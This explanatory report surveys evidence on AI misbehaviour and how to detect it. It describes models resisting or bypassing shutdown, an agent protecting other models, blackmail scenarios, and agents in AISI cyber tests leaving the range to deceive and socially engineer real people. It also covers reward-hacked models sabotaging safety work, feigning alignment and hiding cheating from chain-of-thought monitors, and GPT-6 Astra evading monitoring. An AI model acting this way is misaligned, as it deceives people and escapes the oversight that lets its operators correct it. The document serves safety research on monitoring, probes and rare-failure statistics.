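Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. It ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter measure, counting the model as complying only if it immediately ran the command that would shut it down. With the original instructions, Gemini complied in 7 percent of 1,000 runs. When warned that a shutdown message might appear and told to obey it, Gemini complied in 84 percent. The team then told the model that the shutdown order took priority over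 everything else and that it should comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. With these instructions, Gemini complied every time, as did o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. All three models still complied when told that a newer model would replace them.

The team also removed the conflict by sending the shutdown order after the model had finished its maths problems. Again, all three models always complied. A model with survival as a goal in itself would have had the same reason to resist then. Gemini's written reasoning pointed to another source of confusion, which was whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. This question appeared in a third of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply, and in 89 percent of such runs in the version with the warning.

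Palisade's researchers also think the models were mostly trying to finish the task, so DeepMind's explanation is less of a rebuttal than it may appear. They still disagree about how reassuring this is. According to the theory of instrumental convergence, some intermediate aims are useful for almost any goal. Staying switched on is one of them, because a system that has been shut down can't complete its task. This applies even if the agent has no wish to live. On this view, a model that bypasses a shutdown script to finish a maths quiz is an early, harmless example of the predicted behaviour.

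The reply is that the models complied with clear instructions. If people can set a model's priorities in plain language, they can put obedience to a shutdown order first. But this works only for conflicts that somebody has foreseen, and people deploy agents partly to avoid foreseeing everything. The DeepMind team did not claim that its wording would work in general, and in its test, Palisade's clarified prompts were less effective than that wording. The team's result removes most of the value of Palisade's experiment as evidence of a survival drive, but the practical hazard remains.

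In the experiments where models protected other models from shutdown, the behaviour is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. Fortune (2026) reports that the University of California researchers who ran the experiments suggest two explanations. Models may be copying a human tendency to protect others, or they may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Both explanations are speculative.

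### Lessons from the apes

Summerfield and colleagues, who all worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that research on scheming is repeating the mistakes of ape-language research in the 1960s and 1970s. Several research teams at that time believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace began as an enthusiast, but when he recorded and counted all the signs made by his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting them. Funding for the field soon dried up.

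Critics of this research object first to its reliance on anecdotes. In one of the most widely repeated, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) and claimed to be blind. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model, which couldn't do so itself.

Many studies also lack a control condition, so nobody knows how often the behaviour would occur for ordinary reasons. A study of models playing chess against a strong program counted unexpected moves as hacks, which may simply have been bad moves. This matters less for o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing conflicting instructions with a harmless story. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better might waver between them, just as it wavers between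 finishing a task and shutting down, without alarming anyone.

Their other criticisms concern theory and language. Researchers often write that models "pretend" or "understand that they are scheming" without ruling out simpler explanations. They also have not agreed on what would distinguish scheming from following instructions. In the blackmail scenario, the prompt blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The result therefore shows that the model can produce blackmail, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would do so in a less contrived situation.

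Summerfield and colleagues anticipate several replies, including that a single example is enough when the concern is the worst case. They answer that one bad line call doesn't show whether a tennis player is cheating or made a mistake, so researchers need to find out whether the behaviour recurs. They are right that one example can't establish a propensity, but it can show that the behaviour is possible, which is often what a developer needs to know before giving an agent more access.

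Another reply is that the stakes are high enough to justify accepting weaker evidence. They reject this, arguing that unreliable claims would damage the credibility of the whole field. That is a good reason for researchers to be careful about what they assert, but a developer can still reasonably take an easy precaution against a danger it considers unlikely.

They also consider the reply that capability is dangerous by itself, even if a model has no inclination to scheme. They accept that it creates a risk but think it is a smaller one, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. But somebody has to think of the right instruction beforehand.

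Some newer work addresses part of the criticism. In the DeepMind team's version of the shutdown test, the order arrived after the work was done, which is the kind of control condition that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. Lynch and colleagues count outcomes over repeated runs, publish the transcripts and state that they searched for failures. How hard evaluators had to search also matters. A Palisade researcher says that the team found shutdown resistance in about the second set-up it tried, which suggests the behaviour was fairly easy to provoke. A failure that appears only after a long search may depend on details that would seldom occur together in real use.

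### From small misbehaviour to large

The scenarios are mostly minor or fictional, so their value as warnings depends on a further argument. Thorstad sets it out for shutdown resistance, but the same steps apply to other kinds of misbehaviour:

1. Some leading models today misbehave in some situations.
2. Without substantial intervention, some leading future models will too.
3. Without substantial intervention, some of those models will misbehave even when their actions would lead to catastrophe.

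The first step is well supported and the second is plausible. Thorstad doesn't expect critics to contest either. He objects to the move from the second to the third. Palisade's experiment involved no significant harm and only one kind of task. Once the prompt told models to comply, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. DeepMind's clarifications eliminated the behaviour in the models it tested.

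High stakes could themselves change what a model does. A model may have several goals, and Thorstad points out that an existential catastrophe would defeat many of them. Bypassing a shutdown script in a maths quiz barely interferes with such a model's other goals, but doing the same when people would die would conflict with any concern it had for human welfare. The third step requires assuming either that the model has no such concern or that its other goals outweigh it.

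Small misbehaviour is stronger evidence of large misbehaviour if both have the same cause. A model that cheats because its instructions are unclear should stop when they are clarified, and its cheating is weak evidence of what it would do with more at stake. If the cheating reflects a general disposition to break rules, the model should also misbehave in ways unrelated to the original task.

In an experiment Anthropic reported in November 2025, researchers gave a pre-trained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards success, on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme that were vulnerable to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point, its behaviour deteriorated on unrelated tests. When given the code of a safety research project to work on, it tried to sabotage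 the work in 12 percent of runs. In 50 percent of its responses to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about appearing aligned while hiding other aims. The researchers had neither trained nor instructed it to do these things.

The result supports a common cause, at least in this model, since learning one minor form of cheating brought more serious misbehaviour with it. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers changed the prompt during training to say that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. The wider misalignment therefore did not come from cheating alone, and it seems to have mattered whether the model learned to cheat as something forbidden or as something its trainers allowed.

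So reward hacking is an informative sign only if the evaluator knows how the model learned it. Two models could have identical logs of cheating but differ greatly in how likely they are to sabotage a safety project. The developer can examine the training, but an outside evaluator usually sees only the log. The experiment also provides only limited support for the third step, because the researchers chose tasks on which the model could cheat and taught it how. The worst behaviour they measured occurred in tests and was far from catastrophic.

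Anthropic's ordinary safety training, which again used conversations, made the model behave well in chat but left it misaligned when it worked as an agent. A developer who checked only its conversations would have concluded that the misalignment was gone. The result fits the explanation Kutasov and colleagues give for the blackmail.

### The UK's 122 test runs

In July 2026, AISI observed goal-directed misbehaviour without having set out to test for it. It was comparing two cyber ranges (practice networks), each with a security challenge for an agent to solve. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, to measure what the models could do at their best. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the range and took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists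 19 such actions. Its totals imply the following breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 took such actions in about one run in five. That figure is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left.

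In the most serious action, an agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code into an open-source project. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. Agents also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run malicious code, and planted instructions for other organisations' AI systems to find and carry out.

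AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided. A member of the public who was suspicious of the malicious code opened it only in an isolated environment. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison's blog post *Incident Report* (2026), the agent briefly had access to that environment. The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and raised the alarm. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

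By the definitions in the first table, the agents clearly exceeded their authorised scope and acquired accounts that nobody had approved. There is also good evidence of deception. A summary of one agent's reasoning shows that it planned to delay a supporting comment from its second account to make the comment look independent, which means it knew the impression was false. Scheming fits less well, because AISI had supplied the goal. The agents were trying to solve the challenge, but by means nobody had asked for. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", suggesting a wish granted in a way the wisher would never have chosen.

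An innocent explanation may be that the agent thought the people it was deceiving were characters in the exercise. It seems to have wrongly believed that the open-source project was connected to its task. AISI says the evidence is mixed on whether the agent knew its actions were real. If it did not know, the run is weaker evidence of its willingness to deceive real people, but the danger to the maintainer was the same.

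Willison considers the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing filters. OpenAI told Axios that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). They are right that the set-up made the behaviour possible, but it doesn't follow that the behaviour was predictable in detail. AISI had run tests this way for some time and had not seen a model target real people with social engineering before.

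The incident also bears on the criticism that AISI's own researchers had made a year earlier. Nobody wrote this scenario to invite deception, and the people in it were real. But in a number of runs, a mistake in AISI's prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task, whereas the writers of the blackmail scenario had ruled out legitimate options on purpose. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

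AISI also had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or using the internet against outsiders. It had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It is uncertain whether a sentence in the prompt would have prevented the attacks.

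## Signs in a model's reasoning and internal activity

Before one agent in AISI's test runs posted the comment from its second account, its reasoning already showed that the comment was meant to deceive. A log of actions can show misbehaviour only once it has begun, but a model may write down a plan several steps before carrying it out. Its internal activity may also change measurably before it writes anything.

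With a running agent, the extra lead time may be only seconds, but that is enough for a program to block an action.

### Reading the chain of thought

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's reasoning, along with other relevant information, and flags anything suspicious. It is usually another AI model with instructions about what to look for. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains that the developer can then block the flagged action, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely. The reasoning can be explicit about misbehaviour. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before cheating, and explained that they were transferring money because a website had told them to.

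One reason for this frankness is the design of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models. As a transformer produces each token, information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. A long enough chain of steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they don't need to. This also helps a monitor, but it is less dependable because further training can change it.

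The argument from working memory applies only to harms that take a lot of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues expect these to include many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage that has to escape notice, but not every dangerous action. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) used more than 30,000 questions to measure how much models can do without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take a person a little over three minutes, which leaves little room to plan a complicated attack without writing anything down. But the length of question that models could answer half the time had doubled roughly every year for six years.

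The text can also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect the computation behind the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways this can happen, and each needs its own test:

| How the text misleads | How researchers can test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer first and then writes a plausible justification | Add a hint that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
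| The model needs to write something to reach the answer, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter the reasoning and check whether performance falls as expected |
| The model hides its real reasoning in the choice or order of words (steganography) | Reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning, and check whether performance falls |

A monitor can't use even faithful reasoning if it can't understand it, and some models' reasoning has drifted away from ordinary English. When OpenAI published the reasoning of some misbehaving agents, it added plain-language translations. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures that any capable language model can easily score. Legibility measures whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage measures whether the text includes the steps needed to reach the answer.

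A monitor can also detect warning signs only in the activity it reads. According to CNA, METR estimated in October 2026 that about 75 to 94 percent of agent activity inside OpenAI by GPT-5.5 and models at least as capable was eligible for monitoring.

An incomplete chain of thought can still give useful warnings. A written plan to deceive someone is good evidence of a problem, even if the model left out half of its reasoning. A chain of thought that shows nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence of safety, because the model may have done the incriminating reasoning without writing it down.

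### How training can remove the sign

A developer whose monitor can spot cheating may be tempted to penalise the model during training whenever the monitor flags cheating. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025).

A leading reasoning model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by making a program exit before its tests had run. Researchers first used GPT-4o, a weaker model, only to watch for this cheating. It caught 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the model's reasoning, but 60 percent when it saw only the model's actions.

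In a second experiment, the team lowered the model's reward when the monitor flagged cheating. A model can avoid this penalty by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it, and the second option earns more if cheating is the easiest way to a high score. The penalty stopped some of the cheating, but most of it continued, and the model learned to leave its intention out of its reasoning. A developer who watched only the monitor would have seen the alerts taper off and might have concluded that the model had improved.

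This second experiment was stylised, and the hiding appeared only after enough training against the monitor, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary training would have the same effect. But training reinforces whatever earns the reward, which here was cheating with clean-looking reasoning, so a model can learn to hide its cheating without wanting to deceive anyone.

Developers can unintentionally shape a model's reasoning through training. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights produce a model's reasoning and its final answers, so training the answers to look good may also make the reasoning look better. Developers may also use a monitor to find and repair training tasks that allow cheating. If they repair only the tasks on which models cheat openly, the remaining tasks will tend to reward cheating that the monitor can't see.

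Korbak and colleagues think some supervision of a model's reasoning might make it behave much better, which could justify a small loss of monitorability. They therefore stop short of recommending that developers never train on the reasoning. To make that trade, a developer has to measure monitorability before and after the training. It also needs evidence of better behaviour that doesn't come from the trained reasoning.

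### GPT-6 Astra

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how easy an AI system is to monitor. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, the model it released that day. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

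OpenAI tested three kinds of monitor: one given only the model's reasoning, one given only its actions, and one given both. Each monitor's score combined the share of bad runs it flagged with the share of good runs it left alone, so a monitor couldn't score well by flagging everything. The monitors given the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of text, while the monitor given only actions scored higher on Astra.

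The main cause was that Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. The gap largely closed on several tests when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, but it remained on two. In one of these, which used health questions, extra information from the testers shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them in a way that appeared independent of that information. In a coding test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code tidying, while Sol more often wrote that it was getting round a restriction.

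OpenAI also instructed the models to reason in particular ways, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. When chains of thought were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. When told to think about anything except a trivia question, Astra described sunlight on a desk and then answered the question correctly. This is not very alarming, because recalling a fact takes little reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning on a task that required reasoning.

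In a sabotage test, OpenAI told the models to do a real coding job while secretly doing something harmful, such as disabling monitoring or transferring protected weights. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past a monitor that read only its reasoning. A sensitive monitor that saw everything caught nearly all the attempts. OpenAI's production system was less reliable at prompting a quick response, because Astra sometimes avoided the top-priority rating that pages the security team.

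OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. This is only partly reassuring, since monitorability also fell in tests without that instruction. OpenAI also stresses that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, but this claim relies on other alignment tests. Apollo Research, which ran some of them, thought Astra's low rates of misbehaviour provided little evidence either way, partly because the model often mentioned being evaluated.

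OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, so the mechanism in the 2025 experiment may not have caused the change. If so, keeping monitors out of training won't be enough to preserve the warning sign. Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI found that the model's ability to do tasks without written reasoning increased along with it.

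AISI's tests suggested that the length of task Astra could do this way may have grown about tenfold. Gould and Ward's median estimate was that leading models would pass 25 minutes by 2030. Ten times GPT-5.5's three minutes would be 30 minutes, already above that threshold, although the two sets of tests may not be comparable.

Press reports attributed some of this ability to a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before each written token. OpenAI has not confirmed the design outright, and is quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps.

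Google DeepMind also says its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is harder to monitor than earlier ones, though it still found the model's reasoning legible and saw no spontaneous attempts to hide anything. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish five indicators of monitorability with each release so that outsiders can follow the trend. They found that every indicator had been reported by at least one leading company, but no company had reported all five. They also acknowledge that publishing the indicators may not be enough, since OpenAI released Astra despite reporting the decline in monitorability.

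### Linear probes

If models write down less of their reasoning, developers will have to rely more on internal activity, which is one of the alternatives OpenAI says it is investigating. As a model processes text, each layer produces an activation vector, a list of thousands of numbers, for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns this vector into a single score.

To build a probe for deception, researchers record a model's activations on passages that they have labelled honest or deceptive. They then find the weights w and the offset b that best separate the two groups in the formula

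P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

Here a is the activation vector, and w · a is the sum of its numbers after each is multiplied by its own weight. The probability is near 1 when this sum is large and positive, and near 0 when it is large and negative. The probe is so simple that a developer can run it on every token with little computation, and it can trigger an alert even if the model never writes down what it is doing.

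It is hard to know what the probe has learned, because it picks up anything that separates the labelled passages. In AISI's sandbagging game, for example, double negatives set off the deception probes in a harmless model. Researchers also need examples of the behaviour they are worried about, because a probe trained on staged lies about simple facts may not react to a model quietly sabotaging an experiment.

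### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

Researchers can also look for internal changes without choosing a label in advance. The best-known result of this kind came from studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

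In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect by training models to give bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After learning to give incorrect advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was just as susceptible. The effect also appeared when the team used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. Some of that model's chains of thought referred to a "bad boy" persona.

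To see what had changed inside the models, the team used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few items in a very large dictionary:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction in the model's internal activity, which researchers call a feature, and each f measures how active that feature is. Most f values are zero at any moment, so researchers can often work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most.

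Wang and colleagues compared the activity of about 2.1 million features before and after the bad training. They took the 1,000 that had risen most and adjusted each one in turn to find those that affected the model's behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one.

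The team's explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, including villains. Training on bad advice strengthens its tendency to imitate villains, because they would give such advice, and the model picks up their other habits too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time in previously well-behaved models. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

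In the experiment most important for early warning, Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad data. Each mixture had 6,000 examples, and only the share of bad ones varied.

| Type of bad data | Share at which the persona feature had clearly risen | Share at which the behavioural test found misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Subtly wrong health advice | 5% | 25% |
| Insecure code | 5% | 75% |

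The models trained on 5 percent bad data still scored zero on the behavioural test, so the internal sign was more sensitive. But the team compared separate models trained on different mixtures, and did not show that the feature rises before the behaviour appears in a single model. A model trained on 5 percent bad data might never misbehave, in which case the sign would be a false alarm about the model, even though it correctly indicated bad training data.

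The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but on other tests it was more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. In this case the feature pointed to a problem that the main test had missed, which makes a false alarm less likely.

Acting on this kind of warning can also take little work. A developer can check the training data for errors, and fewer than 200 examples of secure code were enough to restore good behaviour in the model trained on insecure code. That repair worked for one easily reversed kind of misalignment, and Wang and colleagues don't claim it would work for others.

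The experiment was also easier than a developer's real task. The researchers knew what misbehaviour to look for and had models that already showed it, which is how they picked the toxic persona feature out of 2.1 million. When they ranked features by activity on the training data alone, without the misalignment test, that feature and three related to sarcasm were still among the top 100. But the researchers needed the known misbehaviour to show which features caused it. The fine-tuning was brief too, and the longer training that produces a commercial model would change far more features at once.

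### A formula for tipping points

Johnson and Huo, two physicists at George Washington University, have proposed a warning sign that someone could calculate during a single conversation. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (first posted in February and published in *Patterns* on 8 October 2026) derives a formula for when a model will switch from acceptable answers to undesirable ones. They are mainly concerned with small models that run on phones without an internet connection, where no company can filter the output.

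The formula represents each piece of the conversation so far as a vector Pᵢ. The vector B is the average for a set of acceptable phrases, such as statements that the Earth is round, and D is the average for undesirable ones, such as statements that it is flat. A larger dot product between two vectors means that one attracts the model's attention more strongly towards the other. The number of acceptable steps before the switch is

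n* = Σᵢ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) exp(Pᵢ·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B/T)]

rounded up to a whole number, with T a constant set by the model's design. The top line measures how far the conversation so far favours acceptable answers. The bottom line measures how much of that advantage each further acceptable answer uses up. If the conversation already favours D, the top line is negative and the model switches at once. If the bottom line is negative, acceptable answers reinforce themselves and the model may never switch.

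Johnson and Huo give an example with B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5), T = 1 and a conversation that contains the prompt A = (0.4, −0.3) twice. The numerator is 0.303 and the denominator is 0.152, so the model switches after two acceptable steps. Adding two pieces of content at (0.2, 0.2), which lean towards D, reduces the numerator to 0.021, and the model switches after one step. If the two added pieces are instead at (−0.2, −0.2), which lean away from D, the model switches after four.

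The researchers also showed that changing the order of questions could change all of a model's answers. In one test on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the answers were acceptable when a question about vaccines came first and undesirable when it came last. The formula only adds items up, so the order of a fixed set of items makes no difference to the result. The order of questions can still matter because an early question changes the model's own answers, which then become part of the conversation.

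Homeland Security News Wire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* reports that the formula gave the right outcome in 18 of 19 cases, on seven openly available models from three companies. This accuracy is less impressive if the cases were easy to predict. In the February version, which covered six models, a prediction only had to say whether the switch would be immediate or delayed, not give the exact step. The formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, but always guessing "immediate" would have been right in 13. A method with a true success rate of 13 in 18 would do at least as well as the formula about 9 percent of the time by luck.

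Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield, objects that the formula reduces a huge system to one tiny component, which he compares to explaining a car by studying one spark plug. In Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, he adds that the formula cannot represent safety training and that the researchers tested it only on old, basic models. Johnson replies that these models have the same basic design as the leading ones, and that some had billions of parameters.

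*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026), a follow-up, partly answers the objection about size. It extends the formula to a model with 12 billion parameters and reports 19 correct predictions out of 21. But it compares that result with a coin toss, which is easier to beat than always guessing the most common outcome. The follow-up also found that adding the rest of a transformer block shifted the switch by only about one step, which supports treating one component as a stand-in for the block.

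The objection about safety training is harder to answer. Johnson and Huo accept that such training could move B and D far enough apart to prevent the switch, but they argue that new subjects or hostile prompts could bring it back. As evidence about larger models, they cite a study in which ChatGPT answered 60 high-risk prompts 20 times each, and 53 percent of the 1,200 responses were judged harmful. The study shows a safety-trained model can still fail, but nobody could calculate the formula for ChatGPT without access to its internal activity.

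Someone also has to define the undesirable answers in advance, and the February version used only six sample phrases for each category. It misclassified sentences such as "The Earth is not flat", which mention the undesirable idea only to deny it. These limitations may be tolerable in a warning light for a phone chatbot that advises on a few known subjects. Sample phrases would be much harder to write for an agent's attack on a company, because most of the individual commands may look like ordinary work.

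## Rare behaviour and what a clean test shows

Most test runs end without any warning sign. A developer may put an agent through 1,000 tasks and find no attempt to deceive anyone, escape or steal a password. But behaviour too rare to appear in those tasks could still occur often if people go on to use the model millions of times a day.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a model misbehaves with probability p on any one run, and that the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances in another. The probability that n runs are all clean is

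(1 − p)^n

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well when n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a procedure and might conclude that they never would.

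If a model shows no failures in n independent test runs, the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3 percent, so a model used a million times could still fail about 3,000 times. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take three million clean runs. The rule assumes that evaluators notice every failure. If their monitor catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

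The 95 percent in this bound means that a model with a failure rate above 3/n would produce a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate is below 3/n with 95 percent probability. That probability also depends on what the evaluators had reason to believe beforehand. If the previous model misbehaved once in 2,000 runs on average, it would have passed a 1,000-run test without a failure 61 percent of the time, so a clean result from its successor is very weak evidence of improvement.

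Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend including such background knowledge openly in the calculation. Leaving it out doesn't make the calculation neutral, because different "uninformative" starting assumptions give different answers. The bound stays at about 3/n if all failure rates are assumed equally likely at the start, but falls to about 1.9/n under another common choice, the Jeffreys prior.

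The rule can also be too pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this gets worse when several bounds are combined. Suppose a developer tests for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, with 1,000 separate clean runs for each. Adding the 20 bounds gives 6 percent. But the chance that all 20,000 runs are clean is about exp(−1,000 × the sum of the 20 rates), so the 0.3 percent bound on each rate also applies to their sum.

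### Six runs in 141,006

The six runs in which Anthropic found unauthorised access, out of 141,006, come to about one in 23,500. At that rate, the chance that 1,000 runs contain no such case is

(1 − 6/141,006)^1000 ≈ 0.96

A test of 1,000 runs would therefore find no cases about 96 percent of the time. Evaluators would need about 70,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

One in 23,500 is not a measure of how inclined Claude is to break into real systems, because a breach required two things:

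P(breach) = P(route to a real system) × P(breach, given a route)

The first factor depended on people, who had connected the machines to the internet by mistake. Claude could have obtained internet access in all 141,006 runs, but it didn't necessarily encounter a real target in each one. If it had encountered one in only 600 runs, the second factor would have been 1 percent. That factor was much higher in some circumstances. For Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's later experiments, for example, it was 69 percent. An engineer can make breaches much rarer without changing the model by closing the connection, but they become more likely if a customer gives the same model live internet access.

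The six runs were not independent either. Four of them reached the same company in the same scenario, so they are closer to one accident than to four. Counting the three incidents instead of the six runs halves the rate to one in 47,000 and makes it much less certain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number of events is 2.2 to 13.1 with six independent events and 0.6 to 8.8 with three, so the top of the range goes from about six times the bottom to about 14 times. Even three may be too many, since all the incidents stem from a single misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

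Shared causes weaken clean results too. Suppose that evaluators run 20 scenarios 50 times each, and that a model's behaviour depends entirely on the scenario. They have 1,000 runs but only 20 independent observations, and the upper bound on the failure rate across scenarios is about 14 percent instead of 0.3 percent. In less extreme cases, a rough estimate of the effective number of runs is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

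where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 to 1. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 runs are worth about 170, and the bound is 1.8 percent.

Agents that communicate are a worse problem, because one agent's discovery can change what all the others do. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left for them. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's agents also collaborated in planning the intrusion into Hugging Face. If 1,000 agents each have a one-in-1,000 chance of misbehaving and act independently, a test with all of them will be clean 37 percent of the time, and a failure will usually involve one or two agents. If they are so closely linked that either all of them misbehave or none does, the average rate is the same, but the test will be clean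 99.9 percent of the time, and all 1,000 will misbehave at once in the other 0.1 percent.

### Forecasting the worst query

A developer can't run a billion tests before releasing a model, but it can learn more from each test than whether the model passed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this extra information to forecast failures that have not happened yet.

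A model's response to a query is partly random. By sending the same query many times, evaluators can estimate the probability that it produces the bad output, which Jones and colleagues call the query's elicitation probability. A query that doesn't produce the bad output when tried once may still have a one in 10,000 chance of producing it.

Many harmful requests that get a safe response in a single test get a harmful one when repeated thousands of times, at least with small open models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one response to each request, always choosing the most likely next token, it answered 1.6 percent of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 responses to each, with the usual randomness, 74 percent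 of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1 percent to 27 percent.

Next, Jones and colleagues look at the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, because much of the risk usually comes from those. As the number of queries grows, so does the chance that one of them is unusually effective. To find out how quickly the worst case grows, they convert each probability p into a score,

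ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. A result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar extremes, suggests that for the highest scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

This is a straight line, so the evaluators can fit a and b to the ten highest scores in their test and extend the line. For a deployment of n queries, they look up the score that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives

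ψ = −(ln n + b) / a

and converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast for the worst query.

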